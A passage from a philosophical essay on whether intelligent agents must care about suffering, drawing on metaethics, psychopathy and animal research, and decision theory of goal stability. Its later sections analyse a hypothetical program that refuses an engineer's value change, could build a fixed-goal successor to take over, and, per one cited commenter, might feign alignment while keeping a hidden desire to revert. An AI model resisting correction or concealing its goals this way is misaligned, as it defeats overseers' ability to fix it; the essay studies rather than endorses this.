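3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them is compelled to act on them.
4. So a superintelligence would act morally.

Häggström calls the three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but concedes that if it is true, much of his defence of the orthogonality thesis fails. He had argued that a paperclip maximiser which gave up paperclips for a worthier goal cannot have had paperclips as its final goal. That argument assumes that an agent can have such a goal and stick to it, which the Tall Order denies.

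Even if judging suffering bad must move the judge, that wouldn't necessarily save us. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion that the true morality might be hedonistic utilitarianism, on which we should create as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. A superintelligence that followed it would give suffering a great deal of final weight, but it might also turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be the best design for this, so we would all die.

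Two of the premises resemble views that many experts hold. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. On motivation, 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 44.80% towards externalism. The survey had no question on moral scepticism, the view that we can't know moral truths, but Dung says it plays only a minor role in current debates.

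We can't tell from these figures how many metaethicists accept both realism and internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that moral realists are more likely than others to be externalists, in which case the true figure is lower. The internalism in the survey is also much weaker than Häggström's third premise. Internalists think that a moral judgement brings some motivation, and most would allow that other desires can outweigh that motivation. Häggström's premise is that knowledge of moral truth compels an agent to act, so even a philosopher who accepts both realism and internalism might reject it.

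Dung's main objection would apply even if every metaethicist were a strong internalist. He argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what such judgements cause. A strong internalist can accept that a superintelligence might say killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turn everyone into paperclips. She only has to deny that the machine was sincerely judging killing to be wrong, as she does with the ethics professor, and Dung remarks that this is "not comforting".

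The original argument works only if "know" means the same thing in the second and third premises. We might expect a superintelligence to know moral truths because it would be very good at answering moral questions. But the ethics professor also knows them in that sense, and the internalist agrees that he is unmoved. If knowing a moral truth instead requires a sincere judgement, and a sincere judgement requires motivation, then anyone who knows the truth is moved by it. But acquiring that knowledge takes more than intelligence, and we can't infer that a machine has it from its answers in an ethics exam.

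A defender might say that lacking this capacity for moral judgement is a lack of intelligence, and that a superintelligence by definition surpasses us in every intellectual task. Dung replies that the amoralist's failure has nothing to do with his intelligence. The amoralist can write the papers and give the advice, but he lacks the motivation that would turn his opinions into judgements. We could refuse to call a machine superintelligent unless it also had that motivation. The orthogonality thesis would then be false of superintelligence so defined, but the definition would not make a machine that planned just as well without the motivation any less dangerous.

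One could also argue that judging suffering bad probably, rather than necessarily, moves the judge. The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* does this, claiming that intelligence tends to produce true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and that moral beliefs constrain final goals. Dung's point about the meaning of "judgement" doesn't refute the post's argument, which is about what usually causes what. But the argument needs evidence that agents come to care about new things as they learn, and neither realism nor internalism provides any. Among humans, the obvious people to study are psychopaths, whom Dung mentions as possible real-life amoralists.

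Dung relies on something close to Hume's view elsewhere in the paper, where he says that defenders of the orthogonality thesis assume that only what serves a superintelligence's existing goals can motivate it. His reply to the internalist doesn't need that assumption, since he grants strong internalism for the sake of argument. Bostrom also tries not to depend on Hume, and gives three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. A highly intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs. It might be built so differently from us that it has nothing corresponding to what we call beliefs and desires. Or it might acquire the beliefs and be motivated by them, but have other desires strong enough to override that motivation.

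An agent of this last kind wouldn't strictly be indifferent, because it would give suffering a little final weight. The warehouse program was such an agent, since it locked the doors even though it subtracted 0.4 units of output for each point of suffering.

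## People and animals in which recognition and concern come apart

The indifferent agents discussed so far have been imaginary. A real one would have to predict the effects of suffering about as well as its peers can, yet give suffering no weight for its own sake. Psychologists have looked for such people mainly among psychopaths, who often manipulate others skilfully and seem not to mind hurting them.

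Researchers usually identify psychopaths with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a list of twenty items that the psychologist Robert Hare developed from his work in prisons. A clinician reads a prisoner's file, interviews him and gives him up to two points per item. The usual threshold is 30 out of 40 in North America, and often 25 or 26 in Europe. Some items concern personality, such as glibness and lack of remorse, and others concern an impulsive and criminal way of life. Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022) explain in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* that critics object that a man can get a high score mostly from the second kind. Some supposed psychopaths may therefore just be repeat offenders with a long history of drug abuse. Because one item is callousness and lack of empathy, it would be unsurprising to find that high scorers care less than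 other people, but it is harder to establish whether they understand others' suffering as well as other people do.

### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a test designed for children to ten adult psychopaths in secure hospitals and ten other patients. Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three accept that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but deny that a teacher could make it acceptable to hit someone. They treat the rule against talking as conventional and the rule against hitting as moral. The other patients drew this distinction, but the psychopaths tended to say that even talking in class would be wrong whatever the teacher said. The psychopaths were also less likely to say that hitting was wrong because it harmed the victim.

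Blair argued that psychopaths don't feel for victims and so never learn that a victim's suffering is a reason against hitting that no authority can cancel. On this view, the psychopath lacks moral knowledge because he lacks concern, which makes him different from the ethics professor who can explain exactly why he shouldn't tread on gouty toes.

Ten people is a small sample, however, and a man who hopes to be released has a motive to tell a psychologist that he respects every rule. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, removed this motive. They told 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list were morally wrong and half broke only conventions, then asked them to sort the acts, so calling every act morally wrong was no longer an option. A prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict how accurately he sorted them, but his IQ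 and some narrower groups of psychopathic traits did. However, a prisoner could sort the acts correctly by recalling what other people think, without agreeing with any of it.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser made the best-known claim that psychopaths have moral knowledge and ignore it, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010). They gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 men with no criminal record. In each dilemma, harming someone would produce a greater benefit. Seven were impersonal, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. The other 14 were personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups approved of the impersonal harms more often than the personal ones, and the groups did not differ significantly on either kind.

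The study included only 14 psychopaths, so it could have missed quite large differences. On four of the eleven dilemmas about harming one person for the sake of others, the psychopaths approved of the harm more often than the other groups by 20 to 40 percentage points, but a gap of 20 points is only about three men. Their average Checklist score was 27, below the North American threshold for psychopathy.

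The wording of the question matters too. Cima and colleagues asked "Would you" do it, which is a question about choice. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students said both whether they would do the act and whether it was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits differed from the others in what they said they would do, but not in what they called acceptable. However, Cima and colleagues also asked directly how important it is to keep promises and not to steal, and again found no significant difference.

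The second half of their title has less support than the first. They inferred how much the men cared about other people, rather than measuring it, from the men's crimes, their Checklist scores and a test in which the psychopaths' level of the stress hormone cortisol didn't rise under pressure. That test concerned the men's own stress, not their reaction to another person's pain.

Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) studied how victims' suffering affects psychopaths' judgements. They gave 20 psychopathic and 25 other prisoners stories that varied in what a person intended and what happened. The two groups agreed about deliberate harm and failed attempts to cause harm, but the psychopaths judged accidental harm more permissible. Accidental harm involves no bad intention, so anyone who disapproves of it must be giving some weight to the outcome. Young and colleagues suggest that the psychopaths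 failed to appreciate what the harm was like for the victim. Many philosophers would also defend a lenient view of accidents, so the result is better evidence of a difference in judgement than of a mistake.

Larger bodies of evidence suggest that the differences are real but small. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues that found only a slight relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment in which some American online workers judged whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others judged whether society would. The results suggested that people with psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of other people's. Juvenile offenders with such traits show broader abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults do, according to SPSP's *Do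 juvenile offenders have different morals*, a popular article by researchers in the field. The adults may show fewer abnormalities because they have matured, or because they have learned which answers sound good.

### Ability and propensity

A man can know that hitting people is wrong and still not notice, during a robbery, that the shopkeeper is terrified. To find out what psychopaths register when they see someone hurt, Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched short films of one person's hand touching another's, sometimes affectionately and sometimes painfully. The researchers later touched the men's own hands in similar ways to find out which brain regions each man used when he felt the touch himself.

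When the men simply watched the films, many of those regions also became active in the comparison group, but they were less active in the psychopaths. The difference between the groups became much smaller when Meffert told everyone to try to feel with the people in the films.

Two of Meffert's co-authors, Christian Keysers and Valeria Gazzola, concluded that researchers should separate the *ability* to empathise from the *propensity* to do it unprompted. On their view, psychopaths have much of the ability but little of the propensity, and the propensity best predicts whether a person will make a sacrifice to help someone else. Other researchers then pointed to evidence that autistic people's responses can also be relatively normal when the instructions ask for them, and Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in a letter headed *Reply*, considered whether the same distinction applies to autism.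 Most earlier studies of psychopathy couldn't have detected the distinction because, as *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out, they recorded how psychopaths reacted to pictures and noises without asking them to do anything. Those studies showed that psychopaths don't respond normally when given no instructions, but didn't test whether they can.

*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls this interpretation somewhat speculative because Meffert's evidence is entirely from brain scans. A brain region that is active both when a man's hand is hurt and when he watches someone else's hand being hurt may be responding to something else the two experiences share, such as surprise. Meffert's study also did not show that the men who tried to empathise would have treated anyone better afterwards.

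A second experiment, with more participants, gave a less encouraging result. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 prisoners, 37 of whom scored at least 30 on the Checklist. The men looked at pictures of bodily injuries and imagined each happening either to themselves or to someone else. When the high scorers imagined their own pain, the brain regions usually involved in empathy for pain responded normally. When they imagined someone else's pain, the response was abnormal. The higher a man scored for the interpersonal and emotional traits, the weaker the response in his amygdala and insula, two regions involved in emotion. Among the high scorers, these traits also went with activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with reward. Perhaps some of the men enjoyed the thought of someone else's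 pain, which would make them malicious rather than indifferent, but the ventral striatum responds to many things besides pleasure.

If these men can vividly imagine being hurt themselves, Pearce can't easily explain their lack of concern by saying that they don't know what pain is like. They have felt pain, and they can see from the picture that someone else is feeling it. He could still reply that they don't connect their own experience with what they see, and so never represent the other person's pain as it feels to that person. The abnormal pattern in the second condition is compatible with that reply, but we would also expect it if they represented the pain correctly and were less moved by it. A scan can't easily distinguish between these two explanations.

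Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, measured propensity by behaviour instead. Prisoners saw a picture of a room with dots on the walls and a figure facing one wall, and had to say how many dots there were. Most people answer more slowly if the figure can see a different number, even when its view is irrelevant, apparently because they can't help working out what it sees. The psychopaths showed no such delay. But when asked to report what the figure saw, they did as well as the other prisoners, and their own view interfered with their answers to the same degree. Prisoners less affected by the figure's view also tended to have more assault charges.

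The dot task doesn't involve suffering, and some psychologists think the figure slows people down only because it draws attention to one side of the room, as an arrow would. The result still fits what other researchers have found in children. *Thinking about Others' Minds* describes people with psychopathy as able to take another's perspective when it helps them reach a goal, and as ignoring it when it doesn't. This resembles the warehouse program, which would pay for information about soreness only because soreness affects output.

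But someone can often fail to notice suffering without being indifferent to it. Suppose a robber doesn't think about the shopkeeper's terror until someone points it out, and then he stops. He gave the terror some weight all along, but it didn't affect his choice until he thought about it. If he is reminded and carries on, he gives it either no weight or less weight than the money. To tell a lack of attention from a lack of concern, an experimenter would have to direct psychopaths' attention to a victim's pain and then let them pay to reduce it. None of the scanning and dot-counting experiments included that last step.

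### How large the deficits are

Campos and colleagues combined 477 sets of results from 142,692 people. They compared people who scored high on psychopathy with people who did not, and people with a record of antisocial behaviour with people who had none. They measured the differences in standard deviations, so −0.40 means a group's average was 0.4 standard deviations below its comparison group's. The table also gives the percentage of the comparison group that would score below the average member of the psychopathy or antisocial group if scores followed a bell curve.

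| Group | Affective empathy | Cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|
| High psychopathy | −0.40 (34%) | −0.22 (41%) |
| Antisocial behaviour | −0.11 (46%) | −0.43 (33%) |

People high in psychopathy are worse both at recognising what others feel and at being moved by it, but the second deficit is larger. Antisocial groups show the opposite pattern, with a much larger deficit in recognition. The two kinds of empathy therefore don't simply vary together. A smaller study of 110 young adults by Lockwood and colleagues, summarised in *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, found a clearer separation. Psychopathic traits were associated with a weaker emotional response to others but not with worse perspective-taking, while autistic traits were associated with worse perspective-taking but not with a weaker emotional response. *Feeling, caring, knowing* reports that boys with psychopathic tendencies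 said they would care less about a victim's feelings than autistic boys said they would.

The deficits in the table are modest. A third of the comparison group has less affective empathy than the average person high in psychopathy, which doesn't fit well with the popular image of people who feel nothing for anyone. A few individuals may be far more extreme than the average, but to identify one, a researcher would have to test the same person many times on both recognition and concern. When both psychopathy and empathy are measured by questionnaire, some of the relationship may also arise because the questions overlap. People who agree that they don't care about hurting others will score high on callousness and low on empathy.

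The traits closest to indifference are also linked to poorer recognition. Callous and unemotional traits correlated at −0.34 to −0.46 with affective empathy and −0.26 to −0.27 with cognitive empathy. On some tasks, offenders with more psychopathic traits make more mistakes about whether someone feels afraid, happy or sad. Other studies find no such problem. In *Reduced embodied simulation in psychopathy*, 11 imprisoned psychopaths did about as well overall as 18 healthy people at recognising emotions and inferring mental states, although their brains responded differently.

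Some researchers now doubt the standard account of psychopathy altogether. In *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?*, Larsen, McLaren and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of empathy and emotion recognition that used the Checklist. They did so because courts rely on psychopathy assessments in sentencing while scientists increasingly contest long-held beliefs about psychopathy. *A systematic review investigating a tolerance for pain and empathy*, by Alshukri, Blinkhorn and colleagues, describes results on empathy for others' pain as varied and inconsistent among people with psychopathic traits outside prison. Brain research has similar problems. In *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) found mostly null relationships between psychopathy and a large region at the front of the brain to which many theories attribute it.

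Psychopaths are good examples of the indifferent agent only if they recognise suffering much better than they care about it. A fairly narrow range of findings supports that, because they care too much if their empathy turns out to be roughly normal and understand too little if their recognition is impaired as well.

### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

The region that Deming and colleagues reviewed includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead and just above the eyes. Adults who suffer damage there on both sides of the brain often keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules but start to behave badly or foolishly. The best-known patient, known as EVR, was a successful accountant until he had a brain tumour removed at 35. He then lost several jobs, went bankrupt in a venture that his friends had warned him against, and divorced twice. In the laboratory he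 could list solutions to social problems, predict their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas at least as well as other people, but after one such session he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

In 1990, the neurologist Antonio Damasio and colleagues showed pictures of disasters and mutilated bodies to five patients with damage of this kind. Such pictures normally make people sweat slightly, which changes how well their skin conducts electricity. The patients' skin hardly reacted when they only looked at the pictures, but it did react when they also had to describe what they saw. Meffert's experiment found much the same pattern more than twenty years later.

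In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies used these patients to argue against strong moral internalism. They learned moral words before the damage, still use them correctly, and reach ordinary verdicts about what people ought to do. But they lack the usual bodily reaction and, apparently, the usual inclination to act on those verdicts. Roskies concluded that they make sincere moral judgements without being motivated, which strong internalists say is impossible. An internalist could adopt the conditional version of the view instead, but Roskies thought that version would have little substance.

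Michael Cholbi objected that we learn what people believe partly from what they do, so a patient whose behaviour doesn't fit his words may not believe them. Roskies answered that the damage spares memory and language, so there is no reason to think it has removed beliefs that the patients held for decades. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine pointed out that the patients' verdicts mostly concern imaginary people in a laboratory. Internalists care about judgements such as "I ought to help her now", and there is little evidence that the patients make such judgements in real situations and remain unmoved. Kennett and Fine also doubted that the patients are especially immoral, since EVR mostly harmed himself.

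These patients can show only a limited amount about suffering, because they seem to have trouble turning what they know into action, whoever's interests are at stake. In a well-known gambling task, people with this damage keep choosing cards that lose them money in the long run, sometimes after they have worked out which ones are bad. The skin test is also weak evidence about motivation, since people often do their duty without sweating.

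The patients' moral judgements aren't wholly normal either. Cima and colleagues describe studies in which patients judged most dilemmas as other people do but were more willing to approve of a repugnant personal act, such as pushing the man off the footbridge, if it would save several lives. The patients may have been less disturbed by the act itself, but they hardly seem indifferent, since they chose the outcome in which fewer people die.

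Damage in infancy has a different effect. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and others reported on two adults whose injuries to this part of the brain occurred before they were sixteen months old. Both lied, stole and showed little remorse, and unlike patients injured as adults, they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning. Two cases are very thin evidence, but they suggest that people may need normal emotional responses to acquire moral knowledge as children, but not to keep it. Patients injured as adults who know that cruelty is wrong but aren't moved by it might have been able to learn this only because they once cared.

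### Rats that avoid hurting other rats

Researchers can come close to switching off concern in rats to see what remains, though they can't do this in people. Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues (2020) gave rats a choice between two levers that each delivered a sugar pellet. Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, the researchers wired that lever to give an electric shock to a rat in the next compartment. Many rats then used the lever less, although some hardly changed. Rats that had received shocks themselves reduced their use more.

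Rats will give up some food to avoid shocking a neighbour, but not much. They still used the harmful lever less when it delivered two pellets and the harmless lever delivered one, but according to *Exploring rodent prosociality*, they no longer did so when it delivered three. If we treat the rats like the program that subtracts *w* for each point of suffering, avoiding a shock to the neighbour is worth roughly one or two pellets to a typical rat. When Hess and colleagues repeated the experiment with a choice between food with a shock and no food, female rats tended to deliver more shocks than males.

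The researchers then injected a drug that temporarily silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the middle of the brain that is active when a rat is in pain. The drug made the rats avoid the harmful lever less. They could still adapt their behaviour in other ways, so it hadn't just made them stick to an old habit. Unlike a comparison of psychopaths with other prisoners, this experiment shows that the region plays a causal part in avoiding harm.

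The silenced rats may not have recognised their neighbour's pain. *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Carrillo, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports cells in the same region that respond both when a rat is hurt and when it sees another rat shocked. A program trained to estimate the strength of pain from these cells' activity while a rat watched another also worked when the rat itself was hurt. Silencing the region made rats freeze less when another rat was shocked, but did not reduce freezing at a sound they had learned to fear. Silencing may therefore remove information about the other rat's pain as well as the tendency to act on it.

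An experiment could test this by making food appear behind a door only after the neighbour has been shocked. If rats given the drug still learn to go to the door when they hear the neighbour squeak, they must recognise its distress, or at least the sound, even though they no longer avoid the lever that causes it. If they can't learn this, the drug has damaged recognition too.

The experiment also doesn't show why the untreated rats avoid the lever. They may find squealing unpleasant to hear, or they may have learned that it signals danger, which would also explain why rats that have been shocked before avoid the lever more. In either case, the neighbour's pain would matter to them only because of its effect on them. An experimenter could test this by adding a third lever that blocks the noise but not the shock.

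In *The anterior cingulate cortex is necessary for forming prosocial preferences*, Basile, Schafroth and colleagues (2020) studied the same region in six monkeys, using rewards rather than pain. The monkeys learned which pictures meant juice for themselves, for another monkey or for neither, and all six preferred the other monkey getting juice to nobody getting it. The researchers then destroyed the region in three of them. Those three kept some of their preference with the old pictures but didn't develop one with new pictures. Like the patients with early brain damage, they seem to have needed the region more to acquire a concern than to keep it.

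### From evolved brains to designed agents

Nobody has yet found a clear case of a person or animal that recognizes suffering normally but has no concern for it. How much this matters for other kinds of agent depends on why recognition and concern separate only partially in people and animals, and there are at least three possible reasons.

The first is that the same parts of the brain produce both recognition and concern. If a rat registers its neighbour's pain with the cells that register its own, it will probably lose some recognition whenever it loses concern. This link would be a result of how mammals evolved. The warehouse program has no pain cells to reuse, so nothing in its design would make its forecasts worse when *w* falls to zero.

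Another possibility is that people who don't care about others' feelings get less practice at noticing them. Most of us learn to read faces partly because other people's distress bothers us, and a child who isn't bothered has less reason to look. Low concern would then cause poor recognition, and recognition should improve when there is some other reason to pay attention. This would fit the finding that psychopaths do better when someone tells them what to attend to. An artificial agent that loses output whenever it misjudges its workers also has another reason to pay attention.

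Only the third explanation would apply to every agent. On this view, accurate recognition necessarily produces some concern. The human evidence doesn't refute it, since a defender could always say that psychopaths and patients with brain damage don't recognise suffering accurately enough. But if accuracy by itself produced concern, people who recognise emotions less well should care correspondingly less. In Campos and colleagues' analysis, the antisocial groups have nearly normal affective empathy, even though their cognitive empathy is about as far below average as the high-psychopathy groups' affective empathy.

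The warehouse program, whose utility function anyone can inspect, is still the strongest reason to think that recognition and concern can separate completely. The studies of people and animals help show how often a mind that learns to recognise suffering also comes to care about it. In mammals this seems to happen often, with help from brain regions that evolution shaped for pain, parenting and life in groups. An engineer could copy that arrangement or leave it out. Some artificial systems, though, learn about pain from records left by creatures that feel it, and neither the rat nor the warehouse program closely resembles them.

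## Whether indifference survives learning

An agent that is indifferent to suffering today may not stay indifferent. Pearce thought that if an unconscious machine stumbled on consciousness, perhaps through dealing with conscious beings, it would have made one of the most important discoveries there is. He asked how its utility function could then stay the same. He suggested that a paperclip maximiser that came across bliss might trade all the world's paperclips for more of it, because a superior intelligence revises its basic assumptions when the evidence surprises it.

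But scientists revise a theory because its predictions turned out wrong, and a utility function doesn't predict anything. If the warehouse program learns that its workers feel pain, it may have to correct its forecasts, but no fact about pain contradicts a ranking of days by units shipped. If the discovery changes the ranking, it must do so in some way other than by contradicting it.

Whether indifference survives learning depends on how the agent got its goals. Programmers wrote the warehouse program's utility function as a formula and kept it separate from the world model. Training shapes a language model's goals, to the extent it has any, along with everything else it learns, and nobody can point to a line of code that contains them.

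### Why an agent would keep its goals

Suppose an engineer offers the indifferent warehouse program a new utility function that subtracts four units of output for each point of suffering. The doors can still be locked. The program treats accepting the offer as one more action and evaluates it as it would any other:

1. It predicts what it would do with the new function. It would choose the gentle pace, which would score 77, over the locked doors, which would score 74.
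2. It predicts the resulting output, which is 85 units a day.
3. It predicts what will happen if it refuses. It will lock the doors and ship 110 units a day.
4. It compares these two futures using the function it has now, which counts only output, and refuses the offer because accepting would cost 25 units a day.

If the program accepted the change, it would approve of it afterwards, because its new function ranks the gentle pace above the locked doors. But it has to decide before the change, while it still values only output.

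Bostrom makes the same argument about agents in general. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to keep them. The argument covers only final goals, since any sensible agent will drop a subgoal when it learns of a better way to achieve its final goals. Learning about suffering could therefore change almost everything the warehouse program does without changing its final goal.

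Bostrom also lists exceptions. Suppose the workers can read the program's code and refuse to work for a manager that gives their suffering no weight. Without workers the program would ship nothing, so it would accept the engineer's offer and ship 85 units a day. It would no longer be indifferent, although it changed only for the sake of output. But one commenter on the exchange between Pearce and Yudkowsky suggested that a paperclip maximiser that remade itself to please humans might also leave itself a hidden desire to change back at a convenient moment.

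Another of Bostrom's exceptions could make an agent indifferent. If storing part of a utility function takes more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth, the agent has a reason to delete it. The program that subtracts only 0.4 units for each point of suffering made the same choices as the indifferent program in all three situations in the earlier table. If it expected to face only those situations, it would delete the penalty to save space.

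People seem to be a counterexample to this, because they reconsider what they want out of life and sometimes change it. Dung agrees that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goals too, but says it might have no motive to change them. He suggests two reasons why people would be different. One is that people's final goals are really basic drives, such as the need for food and air, which nobody revises. This seems too narrow, given Bostrom's example of someone who decides to have a child, knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake although they don't particularly value it yet. Dung's other reason is that many AI systems get their goals from a process independent of their reasoning, while people may not. The warehouse program certainly got its goals this way.

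### Learning without knowing what one will learn

The engineer told the program exactly what the new function would be. In the same 2013 exchange, a commenter called whowhowho objected that an agent gets no such warning before it learns something. A paperclip maximiser has to learn in order to make more paperclips, and it can't tell which knowledge will be useful before acquiring it, so it will eventually study what suffering feels like. If this changes what it wants, it will be too late to refuse. It could avoid the risk by refusing to learn, but then it would make fewer paperclips.

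Another commenter replied that new information changes an agent's plans but not its preferences among fully described outcomes. An agent that learns a fact *e* replaces P(*o* | *a*) with P(*o* | *a*, *e*) in the expected-utility formula and leaves U(*o*) unchanged. If the warehouse program learns that painkillers prevent walkouts, it may switch to a different pace of work, but it still prefers 110 units to 85. The commenter allowed that an agent might give up paperclips if making them had only been a rule of thumb for getting something else it wanted, but in that case paperclips were never its final goal.

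An agent that ranks outcomes by a written formula would probably remain indifferent as it learned about others' pain. What it learned could change the formula only through a route from the world model to where the formula is stored, and the programmers didn't build one. But an agent might use the same circuits to represent people and to rank outcomes. Studying people closely could then alter the ranking, and the agent would have to decide whether to risk that change.

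Someone asked whether the maximiser should simply avoid learning. Gandhi, for example, would probably refuse to read a book of magic that would help him do good but was likely to turn him evil. Whowhowho answered that Gandhi knows in advance what the book does, whereas the maximiser doesn't know which discovery will change it. But an agent can weigh a risk without knowing exactly where it lies. Suppose a study of the workers' experience would raise output with the doors locked from 110 to 112. The study also has a probability *p* of giving the program the engineer's function, in which case it would choose the gentle pace and ship 85. By the program's present standard, the study is worth

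112(1 − *p*) + 85*p* = 112 − 27*p*,

which is more than 110 as long as *p* is below 2/27, or about 7%. Whowhowho was therefore right that an agent might knowingly put its indifference at risk, but it would do so only when the risk was small enough.

Bostrom notes that information never has negative value in the standard formal models. Those models also assume that the agent will still want the same things once it has the information. Here the value of the study minus the value of ignorance is 2 − 27*p*, which is negative if *p* is 10%.

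A third reply was that a maximiser which expected its values to drift could find out how to design a system whose goals stay fixed, build one, and let it take over. If such a successor reduced the warehouse program's yield by one unit a day, it would still yield 111 for certain. That is better than staying ignorant, and better than the gamble whenever *p* is above 1/27, or about 4%.

The program would have to build and check the successor before learning whatever would change its own goals, and the research needed to do this is itself a kind of learning. The commenter who proposed the idea conceded that things would be different if no such design were possible. The warehouse program shows that some agents can have goals that learning doesn't change. An agent whose goals are spread through a neural network would have more trouble, because it would first have to understand its goals in enough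 detail to write them down.

Even if the maximiser took the risk of learning and its values changed, it wouldn't necessarily start to care about suffering. Another commenter pointed out that there is no reason to expect unstable values to settle on ones humans would like. An agent that cared about suffering would run the same risk whenever it learned something, and might end up indifferent.

### When the world model gains a new category

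Unlike in the cases so far, an agent's goal may stop making sense when the agent learns something new. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose utility function refers to things in its *ontology*, meaning its model of what its environment contains. If the agent adopts a better model, the function may no longer determine what it prefers. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows only classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and has to work out what its goal now means.

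A designer could avoid such crises by defining the utility function over the agent's sensory inputs, since the set of possible inputs never changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, and an agent might manipulate a signal that only represents what happens there.

The discovery of pain doesn't cause an ontological crisis for the warehouse program. Its utility function refers to units shipped, and a unit shipped is the same thing whether or not the person who packed it was in pain. A discovery leaves a goal undefined only if it splits a category that the goal uses, though Pearce may be right that the discovery of pain is momentous.

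Suppose an older version of the program did use such a category. It valued each hour of a worker's time at 10 if the worker was fast, 6 if slow and 0 if absent. The program now learns that "slow" covers two conditions, "tired" and "in pain", and its utility function has no number for either.

De Blanc's proposal is to carry the old values over with a map, φ, that matches each new state to old ones. The match can be partial, so φ(*o* | *s*) is the share of new state *s* that the map assigns to old state *o*. The new utility is then

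U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × U_old(*o*), summed over the old states *o*.

The obvious map sends both "tired" and "in pain" to "slow", so each is worth 6. The program can now predict, for instance, that a tired worker recovers after a break and that a worker in pain is likely to leave, and it may buy painkillers for that reason. But if a tired worker and one in pain had the same output and the same prospects, the program would have no preference between them. Suffering now has causal relevance and instrumental weight, but its final weight is still zero because the old function did not distinguish pain from tiredness.

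But other maps are possible. De Blanc requires that φ depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states, and that it match their states nearly one to one when the models are nearly the same. To find such a map, he looks for translations in both directions that let each model replace the other with as little error as possible in predicting what will happen next and what the agent will observe.

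He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four locations, then discovers it has five. The best map his search program found matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and divided the new middle location almost equally between the two old middle locations. The agent's goal survived because only the right-hand end had any value.

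A worker in pain might be like that middle location. Suppose the old model gives a slow worker a 10% chance of being absent tomorrow and assumes an absent worker never comes back. In reality, half of the workers who are in pain today will be absent tomorrow. The table compares two maps only by how well the old model predicts what happens to a worker in pain.

| "In pain" counts as | Predicted chance of absence tomorrow (really 50%) | Predicted chance of being at work today (really 100%) | Value carried over |
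|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10% | 100% | 6 |
| Half slow, half absent | 55% | 50% | 3 |

The second map is much more accurate about the future but much less accurate about the present. If the program adopts it, it will value an hour of tiredness at 6 and an hour of pain at 3, so it will prefer the tiredness even when everything else is equal. It will then give suffering some final weight, but only because the translation is rough, not because it has discovered that pain is bad.

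The facts about the workers determine how many errors of each kind a map makes, but not how much each kind should count. De Blanc adds the errors together, but someone else could give more weight to tomorrow. His method also ignores the utility function when it chooses the map, so it takes no account of why anyone valued "slow" at 6. If the designer cared only about lost output, 6 is a reasonable value for pain too, but if he gave slow workers a low value because they looked miserable, pain should probably be worth less. The program could ask the designer, but it would need some reason to act on his answer. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

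An agent can also lose concern for suffering when the concepts it uses to describe the world change. Suppose a program counts "distress" as lost output and then learns to distinguish bodily damage from felt pain. If it applies the whole penalty to damage, it will stop counting migraines, which can hurt without damaging the body.

### Whether moral and other learning develop together

Most current AI systems get their goals from training rather than from a formula someone wrote, so learning might shape their goals as well as their forecasts. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests how this could produce concern for others. He hypothesizes a "root connection" between becoming fully responsive to evidence and becoming fully responsive to what matters ethically. If he is right, engineers couldn't easily remove ethical responsiveness from a highly intelligent system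 without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

Railton starts from how infants learn. A baby depends on other people more than on anything else, so it has to predict them. It may begin by treating their minds as copies of its own, but it predicts better once it represents their aims and beliefs separately. It also has to trust people before it has evidence that they are trustworthy, because it can't get that evidence without trusting them first. By their second year, toddlers will help a stranger finish a task the stranger has failed at, without encouragement or reward. Railton argues that much of what we call an individual's intelligence, including language, comes from this kind of cooperation.

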